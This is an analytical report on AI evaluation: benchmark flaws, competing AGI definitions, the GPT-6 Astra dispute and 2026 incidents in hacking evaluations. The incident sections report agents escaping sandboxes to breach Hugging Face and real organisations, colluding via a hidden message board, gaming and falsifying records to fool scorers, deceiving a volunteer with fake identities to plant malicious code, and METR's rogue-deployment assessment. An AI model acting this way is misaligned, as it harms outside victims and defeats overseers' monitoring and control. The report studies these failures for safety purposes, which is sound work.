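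Leaks and faults can partly cancel out. Suppose a model can solve half of the sound problems that it hasn't seen:

- If a fifth of the test is impossible, the model scores 40 per cent.
- If the test is sound but the model has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of it, the score is 65 per cent.
- If the test has both problems, and the memorised answers pass even on faulty questions, the score is 58 per cent.

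The last score is close to the model's true ability of 50 per cent, but only by luck. Knowing that a benchmark contains errors therefore doesn't show whether its scores are too high or too low. A pass on a question that leaves out information needed to answer it is a useful warning sign, because the model has probably seen the answer.

According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that an AI model used to grade answers may rate one safe because it includes a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. The company also warned about leaked questions and about models that find shortcuts to a passing score. All three faults make a model look safer than it is in a safety test, and leaks and shortcuts also make it look more capable than it is in a test of ability.

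A model can also earn a high score legitimately and still do badly at real work. The International AI Safety Report gives several examples from research published before December 2025. Adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem could significantly reduce accuracy, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an AI agent's entire task. In one study, models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. A benchmark without distractions and with mostly American material would not reveal these weaknesses.

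Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses, but the pattern has continued. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, citing work by Rabanser and colleagues, reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they do reliably in real tasks. In a recent example, the leading models failed to meet Epoch's standard for ordinary office work.

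In medicine, researchers seldom check whether AI test results carry over to practice. According to the International AI Safety Report, AI systems have diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors in some simulated cases, but they lacked the reliability needed for real clinics. Of the 11,628 publications that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, only 2.5 per cent used a randomised, controlled or prospective design (one that follows people forward in time), and just 84 were randomised trials. For most medical uses, there is therefore little direct evidence of whether test results overstate the benefit, or by how much.

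Tests of dangerous abilities raise the same doubt. A model that passes a written biology test may know the theory but be of little help to a novice whose experiments keep failing. Open Philanthropy therefore wants tests that can "rule in" a serious risk, meaning that a strong result would be compelling evidence that the model could help cause serious harm. Attack simulations that compare people working with and without a model come closer, because they measure what the model adds to people's own abilities. They need human participants and take longer than automated tests. Even if a trial found that a model didn't help novices, people with more skill or a newer model might still benefit.

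A benchmark can overstate how useful a model is while its developer still underestimates how dangerous it is, because most paid work requires reliability but a crime may require only one success. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 60 per cent of benchmark attempts but only 20 per cent of attempts on real networks. A company that wanted dependable security testing would be disappointed. But an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89).

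Evidence that tests overstate capabilities is therefore strongest against the idea that today's best systems are already general without anyone realising. It is much weaker against the possibility of a single unrecognised ability, because an inflated coding score provides no information about an ability nobody tested.

Researchers have measured a trend only in timing, and only in academic papers:

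| | What researchers have measured | Is there a trend? | Which way does the error run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions on three listed capabilities in six benchmarks | Unknown, because the study made one count | Systems can look weaker than they are, because tests miss abilities |
| **Timing** | Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 10.45 points; Bin Tareaf and colleagues found an average delay of about 18 months in medicine by mid-2026 | Both gaps are widening | Current systems usually look weaker than they are |
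| **Accuracy** | Separate studies have compared tests with practical performance, without a common scale | Unknown, because nobody has repeated one measure over time | Leaked questions and tidy tasks make systems look stronger; faulty questions and poor setups make them look weaker |

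## Would people recognise a general system from its results?

Even if tests are accurate, people might accept every score and still disagree about whether a system is general. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a general system. OpenAI advertised Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, which makes the test, wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

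### Definitions that measure different things

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The paper adds that people now often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system.

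In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system by how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds: a "Competent" general system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The language models of 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below "Competent".

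Even this verdict has caused confusion. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the framework classed current systems as competent narrow AI, not as AGI at any level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the framework treats a system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality instead.

A percentile also depends on who is in the comparison group. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Fewer than one adult in 100 is a doctor, so a system could diagnose illnesses better than 99 per cent of that sample and still be worse than most doctors.

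Burnell and colleagues want to compare systems with people on ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. They expect a system that beats the median person on all ten to perform well in many real situations. Most people would not meet this standard. If the faculties were independent, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but it can't exceed half.

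*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in range and skill. It adapts tests that psychologists give to people and groups them under ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent. A system must score 100 per cent to count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
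| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A system with full marks on everything except storing memories would score 90 per cent and still not count as AGI, even if it could do most work that fits into one session. Many educated people would probably score below 100 per cent too, since one sample question asks for the molecular shape of sulphur tetrafluoride.

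OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects in the Australian technology magazine Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Under this definition, a change in wages could make a system count as AGI even if the system itself stayed the same.

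ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition follows François Chollet's 2019 argument that skill at a task does not by itself show intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes such definitions as measures of different quantities, not rival estimates of the same one. The paper applies them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Levels of AGI, the Hendrycks battery and Chollet's definition did not, and the economic definition could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. A single person chose and scored the definitions, using sources from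 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, in addition to the model's near-perfect results on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. These results are extraordinary, but none compares Astra with skilled adults across most kinds of work. Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

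The consultancy Forrester published its own criteria for AGI in August 2025, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets them. But a system at Forrester's lowest stage of AGI only has to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, so a system that most people would call narrow could qualify.

| Definition | What a system must do | Published evidence on Astra | Is Astra AGI? |
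|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI ("Competent") | Match the median skilled adult on most tasks | Top scores in a few fields | Unproven |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten abilities | No published score | Doubtful, because of long-term memory |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for office work | Doubtful |
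| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | Human-level efficiency on one set of games | Unproven |
| Forrester | Build tools, learn and collaborate, under supervision | Wrote its own software during games | Yes, barely |

Memory is in doubt because, as Forrester notes, Astra loses what it learns when the run ends. A product built on Astra could save notes to a file and consult them the next day. Whether that counts as long-term memory depends on whether testers assess the model or the whole system, and Burnell and colleagues would assess the whole system.

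ARC Prize gave several reasons for withholding the label. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that mastering the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve them in the Standard harness, where Astra did much worse.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested that it was "close, at least". Nvidia and OpenAI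 both profit from excitement about AI, so their leaders' declarations are weak evidence without a definition that others can check.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

Seven months before Astra's release, four academics had argued in the journal *Nature* that existing language models were already general. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition: a general system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Their argument has four steps:

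1. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect, masters every field or makes discoveries like Einstein's. A fair standard for machines can't require these things either.
2. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads.
3. Language models have produced the same kinds of evidence, and often stronger evidence than people ask of each other.
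4. So if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires a system to hold an adequate conversation. In March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues place leading models in the first two tiers.

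The argument is strongest as an objection to double standards, since most people would fail Burnell and colleagues' ten-faculty test and many would score below 100 per cent on the Hendrycks battery. But a person who fails such a test can usually still hold a job, learn from mistakes and remember what happened last week, and sceptics doubt that language models can do these things.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that companies can train models for benchmarks without achieving it. In one experiment they cite, models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers.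 The ratings alone would not have shown this difference, which could matter a great deal in practice.

Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that forecast depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Their claim that models struggle with long tasks has also become less true, as METR's time horizons show. But the leading models' later failures at office work support their wider point that test scores can overstate practical ability.

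Other critics argue that performance, however good, would not be enough. In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) says that statistical prediction of the next piece of text fully explains what a language model does, so nobody needs to assume it is intelligent. He would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain. By that standard, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't show which tasks it can do, so developers would still have to test it.

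The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful version of the objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In principle, an enormous look-up table could store a suitable reply to every possible typed message. It would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that how a system produces its answers matters, and that it is reasonable to treat a human's answers and a computer's differently. This is a good reason not to define intelligence by behaviour alone, but it concerns what to call the system, not what the system can do. A table that could answer any question would be just as useful to a scientist, or to an attacker, as an intelligent machine that gave the same answers.

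Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do but reject the demand for a body as biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly criticises them for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and finds more fault with the question than with their answer to it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay, takes the most extreme position, that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system AGI would have to reproduce. Someone who holds that view would take a perfect score on every test to show only that the tests were inadequate.

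### Will there be an alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted this sort of confusion in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. About 75 per cent of students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

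Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. Smoke can also reveal a fire, but it doesn't give people that assurance. He expected no event to do this for AGI. Some experts would take each advance seriously while others explained it away, and many would go on calling AGI distant until it was very close. He pointed out that Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility three years before he built the first reactor to sustain one.

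Fermi's mistake shows that a leading expert can be wrong about his own field, but Yudkowsky chose the example because it fitted his argument, and experts have also expected many inventions that never came. Better evidence for his claim about alarms comes from September 2026, when the president of a leading AI company suggested that AGI had arrived and people mainly argued about definitions in response. Repeated declarations may even make people more likely to dismiss a correct one. Researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in 2023, Chen and colleagues announced its arrival in February 2026, and Brockman and Huang did so in September.

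Thresholds for specific abilities can still lead a company to take precautions, even without agreement that a system is AGI. OpenAI's safety framework had defined a "critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios, Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level, and the company delayed its release for more safety testing and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities. But a company can set such thresholds only for abilities it has thought to list.

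### Moving the goalposts

People have often redefined intelligence after a machine succeeded at something that seemed to require it, such as chess. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" for this reason. In the Astra dispute, each side accused the other of moving the goalpost. Forrester complained that independent experts keep shifting the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. He singled out Marcus, who had helped to write the Hendrycks definition but now preferred ten requirements from a bet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complained that others had weakened the term so that existing systems would qualify.

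Changing a standard can be reasonable. If experts expect that only a general system could play championship chess, and a program that can do nothing else then does so, they have learned that chess was a poor test of generality. ARC Prize also had to revise an expectation. It had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they could finish, but once leading models had worked out how to play a game, they generally needed about as many moves as people. ARC Prize reported that it had been wrong and began work on new tests.

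The change is suspicious when someone has said in advance that a result would be sufficient and then rejects it. ARC Prize had said that success on ARC-AGI-3 would not be sufficient, so its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent. The best protection is to publish a standard before the results are in, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. If a later system scores 100 per cent on their battery of tests, anyone who endorsed the battery will have to accept that the system is AGI or explain what the tests missed.

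### Does the failure of tests prove generality?

In *Quacks, Ergo Duck* (2026), Mark Pesce of the University of Sydney argues that the difficulty of testing AI is evidence that AGI has arrived. He says AI evaluations are breaking down for the same reasons that human intelligence has been hard to measure for 150 years: the ability doesn't divide neatly into parts, systems outgrow each benchmark, and the criteria keep changing. Since the difficulties are the same, he concludes that the thing being measured must be the same too.

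A test's failure to measure a system doesn't show that the system is general, because tests often fail for other reasons. A narrow system can also get full marks, as a pocket calculator does on arithmetic tests. Burnell and colleagues list causes of misleading results that are unrelated to generality, including leaked questions, tasks that don't isolate the intended ability, and models that answer differently each time. Some testing problems are even evidence against generality. For example, a model whose accuracy changes when testers add a single space to a question is hard to measure because it is fragile.

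Serious trouble in evaluating a system is only weak evidence that the system is general if narrower systems are also hard to test. Suppose, using invented figures, that evaluations run into serious trouble 95 per cent of the time with a general system and 80 per cent of the time with a narrower one. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 20 per cent confident that a system was general should be only about 23 per cent confident after seeing its evaluations run into such trouble.

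AI benchmarks are also only loosely comparable to human intelligence tests. Psychologists score an intelligence test against a population whose abilities change slowly, so a good test can stay useful for years. AI benchmarks become too easy mainly because developers keep releasing better models, and this would happen even if developers were only improving a set of separate skills.

If testers kept inventing tasks in unrelated fields and a system passed them all at the first attempt, they would have good evidence that it was general, which would support Pesce. METR's November 2026 results don't show this kind of success, since the models designed no useful evaluations.

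### Disagreements about words and about abilities

A simple way to find out what people disagree about is to ask them to predict how a system will do on a particular task. They are arguing about words if their predictions match, and otherwise somebody can test the system on that task.

Much of the dispute over Astra was about terminology. ARC Prize and OpenAI agreed on the scores, and Marcus accepted that the model was impressive. In the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as writing that several reports suggested "a genuine advance". Aguilera Briones describes the 2023 argument over "sparks" of AGI similarly, saying that people largely agreed on what the model did but not on whether it counted as general intelligence.

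Walsh's remark about the eight-year-old is different because it predicts a failure that anyone can look for, as does Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that models become unreliable when conditions differ slightly from a test. If the critics are wrong about such failures, they have missed abilities that the system has, while an error by Brockman and Huang would mean they had credited it with abilities it lacks.

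The September dispute therefore gives little support to the strong conclusion that a fully general system could exist without anyone recognising it. Either Astra wasn't general, or it was and Brockman and Huang recognised this within days.

Arguments about how to define AGI can still do practical harm. Aguilera Briones points out that the chosen definition can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. It can also influence what people test. A laboratory manager who is sure that a language model only recombines old text may never ask it to design an original experiment, and one who believes that AGI has arrived may not check whether the model can do a routine job reliably. Either could leave an ability or a weakness undiscovered.

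## How could an unrecognised capability cause serious harm?

An undiscovered capability does no harm until somebody uses it or the system uses it in its own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists three conditions that must combine for harm to occur, which are means (which harmful actions AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards). A developer who misses a capability underestimates the system's means.

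Motive depends on a system's tendencies, which are different from its capabilities. A tendency, or propensity, is how readily a system does something in a given situation without being asked. A locksmith can open a neighbour's front door but doesn't, and you can't be sure of that just from watching her pass a locksmith's exam. The motive need not be malicious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system can cause harm without being conscious or hostile, for example because someone specified its objective badly.

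### Four routes to harm

A missed capability can lead a developer to choose safeguards that are too weak. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model's hacking ability under its safety framework, and a "Critical" rating requires stronger protection than "High". If testers underestimate a Critical model and rate it High, the company can follow its own rules and still release the model with too little protection. Recognising the capability before release, when staff turn the test results into a rating, would change the outcome. Anthropic, for example, noticed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability in time to hold the model back.

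Harm can also happen inside the company before release. Developers run new models for weeks or months in training and testing, often with fewer safeguards than the released version has. They have to decide how to contain a model before they see the test results, because the containment must be in place to run the tests. To prevent harm at this stage, they need to recognise a dangerous capability by the time they decide what the model can access.

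METR studied this risk in early 2026 with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR's access depended on the companies' goodwill, because they could redact information or drop out without an announcement.

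After release, outsiders may draw out an ability that the developer missed, by building a better harness or fine-tuning the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still block certain requests or withdraw the model. It loses those options if it has published the model's weights (its parameters), because anyone can copy the files and nobody can recall every copy. To keep a dangerous ability out of others' hands, the developer then has to recognise it before publication, though a later discovery can still help potential victims defend themselves.

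Finally, a system may use the ability during an ordinary task, to get round an obstacle in a way its developer didn't know was possible. No attacker is involved, and a filter for dangerous requests won't catch this because the request was harmless. If the developer had known about the ability, it could have given the system fewer permissions or watched it more closely.

Three incidents in 2026 provide evidence about the routes that involve internal use and the system's own work, but not about what happens after a developer publishes weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models will soon have hacking abilities comparable to those of OpenAI's own models, which would make the route through published weights more important.

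### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access.

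The agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared. They used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

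METR concludes that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI knew about the models' ability to hack, since it was running the test to measure that ability, but it misjudged the containment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the controls reflected the company's understanding of the threat at the time. They did not stop agents that could find and combine several unknown flaws, so OpenAI had underestimated how strong the ability was in practice.

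OpenAI also misjudged the models' tendencies. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model and some of those may be impossible, yet they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, but METR found that over 90 per cent took part among 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

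In a later experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the harness and instructions that ChatGPT uses could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Testers remove such restraints to see what a model can do, but this also makes the model more likely to do it.

### What the agents could do together

The agents' ability as a group was the nearest thing to an unrecognised capability in the July incident. OpenAI intended to test them separately, but they pooled their discoveries and computing time. METR judges that they reached several milestones that even long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others, whereas an agent working alone could not have learned anything from an experiment that ended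 its own run.

METR is cautious about how much the group added. It did not test experimentally how hard the milestones were, and some of the coordination may have distracted the agents. The agents also never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

OpenAI knew that its models could collaborate, because it had trained them to use an official tool for this. It did not foresee that agents with different tasks would find each other without the tool and work together for days. Like the French doctors in Panama, OpenAI had missed a link between things it already knew about. Testers who base a safety rating on agents working alone could miss this kind of ability, however carefully they measure each agent.

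### Warnings that did not reach the right people

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. It repaired the service and restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again the next day.

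According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Some people at OpenAI knew about the danger, but the people who decided whether to restart did not. In this report's terms, this was a misread result, and better capability tests would not have solved the problem.

Better monitoring might have given warning of the breach. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident with the same behaviour in mind.

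### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

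The models used basic, well-known techniques and did not need to break out of anything. Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills since February 2025 and knew that they could do far more than this. The containment failed because nobody had checked it properly, and a much weaker model might have caused similar harm.

The outcome depended partly on how each model tended to behave. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour but acknowledges that three different incidents are not a controlled comparison.

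### Live internet access at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to find out what models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, so it gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

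Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are only a rough guide to the difference between the models, because most of the actions came from one long sequence of activity and some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

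Models' ability to write persuasive messages and code was already known, but AISI had not anticipated that an agent would deceive real people, unprompted, to finish a test. The instructions did not rule this out. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI says it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

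### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August shows how a developer can act before it is certain what a model can do. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

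OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of strong results and advice from experts. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presented the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, the stricter controls would have started 25 days later.

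The warning could have come earlier. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but on 19 July agents running a related model gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. They used credentials left behind by earlier agents, so this was weaker evidence of the model's ability than breaking in without them would have been.

OpenAI could act on its uncertainty because hacking was already on its list, so it had a definition to compare the results with and knew which controls would help. It would have had neither the definition nor that knowledge for an ability nobody had thought of.

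### How far does the step to catastrophe hold?

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts one must also explain how the harm spreads, why people fail to stop it, and why society can't recover. Evidence for one of these steps doesn't establish the next. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can get past some real defences and do damage, but Hugging Face cut them off within about two days of the first intrusion.

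People may not always notice so soon:

| Incident | When the activity took place | Who noticed first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 13 July |
| Breaches in Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic | 23–24 July |
| Actions in AISI's runs | 25–28 July | AISI | 28 July |

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed it five days before OpenAI announced that its models were behind it. In Anthropic's case, the two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything, and the earliest breach stayed hidden for about three months. Hacking leaves records that people can search afterwards, but manipulating people in conversation might leave nothing that looked unusual.

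Agents may interfere with the records too. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications, in which the agent made the record of an action differ from what happened. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that they wanted to deceive people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. METR says its search might have missed more sophisticated falsifications.

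Partly because of these difficulties, some researchers don't expect a long series of harmless warnings. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the people who investigated the attack for METR's report called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The summer's other incidents count somewhat against this judgement, because they also ended without a disaster.

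An unrecognised capability causes serious harm only if there is also a motive and an opportunity to use it, which lowers the probability of such harm. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability nobody has recognised, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a person or the model itself attempts something seriously harmful with it. If the attempt has a 30 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, and there is then a 20 per cent chance that people fail to stop it in time, the probability of serious harm is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.6 per cent.

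But failing to recognise the ability can also weaken the other barriers. If the developer chose its safeguards for a weaker model and its staff don't know what to watch for, the chance of getting past the safeguards might be 60 per cent and the chance of stopping the harm only 50 per cent. The probability of harm then rises to 3 per cent, five times as high, with no change in the motive. These figures are invented, but the incidents at OpenAI and AISI both involved safeguards that had been adequate for weaker models. This effect on the other barriers is the best reason to think missed capabilities matter more than they appear to in a simple list of separate conditions.

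The calculation assumes that the ability exists, and not knowing whether it does can't justify that assumption. If a developer discovers that it has never tested a model for some ability, it has a reason to run the test. But it needs other evidence, such as strong results on related tasks, before it can claim that the model would probably pass.

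## What can be done about capabilities nobody has listed?

A developer can't write a test for an ability it hasn't thought of, but it can let people explore a model without a list of abilities to check. Users exploring GPT-4's base model this way discovered that it could name the author of a comment. Developers also employ red-teamers to probe a system for weaknesses, and some of them work without a script.

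The main limit on what testers can find is the number of conversations they hold. Suppose a model shows an unsuspected ability in one conversation in 5,000, and people notice it half the time. If 50 testers hold 40 conversations each, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 18 per cent. Testers also explore what interests them, and they may not recognise good work in a field they don't know. A mixed group helps with both problems, but it can't hold as many conversations as the public will.

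### Models that invent the tests

Lack of time is less of a problem if a computer does the exploring. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. Each round has four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
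2. It proposes a new kind of task, writes the instructions and scoring as a computer program, and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

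With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, from Sudoku to legal interpretation, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence in the right order.

Human reviewers considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though these tended to be slightly too high and were less reliable on the hardest tasks. One of the published successes suggests how false discoveries can arise. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from its front, side and top views, and Lu and colleagues present its answer, a square pyramid, as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But if the views are read literally, the front is seven units tall and the side is five, so no solid fits both.

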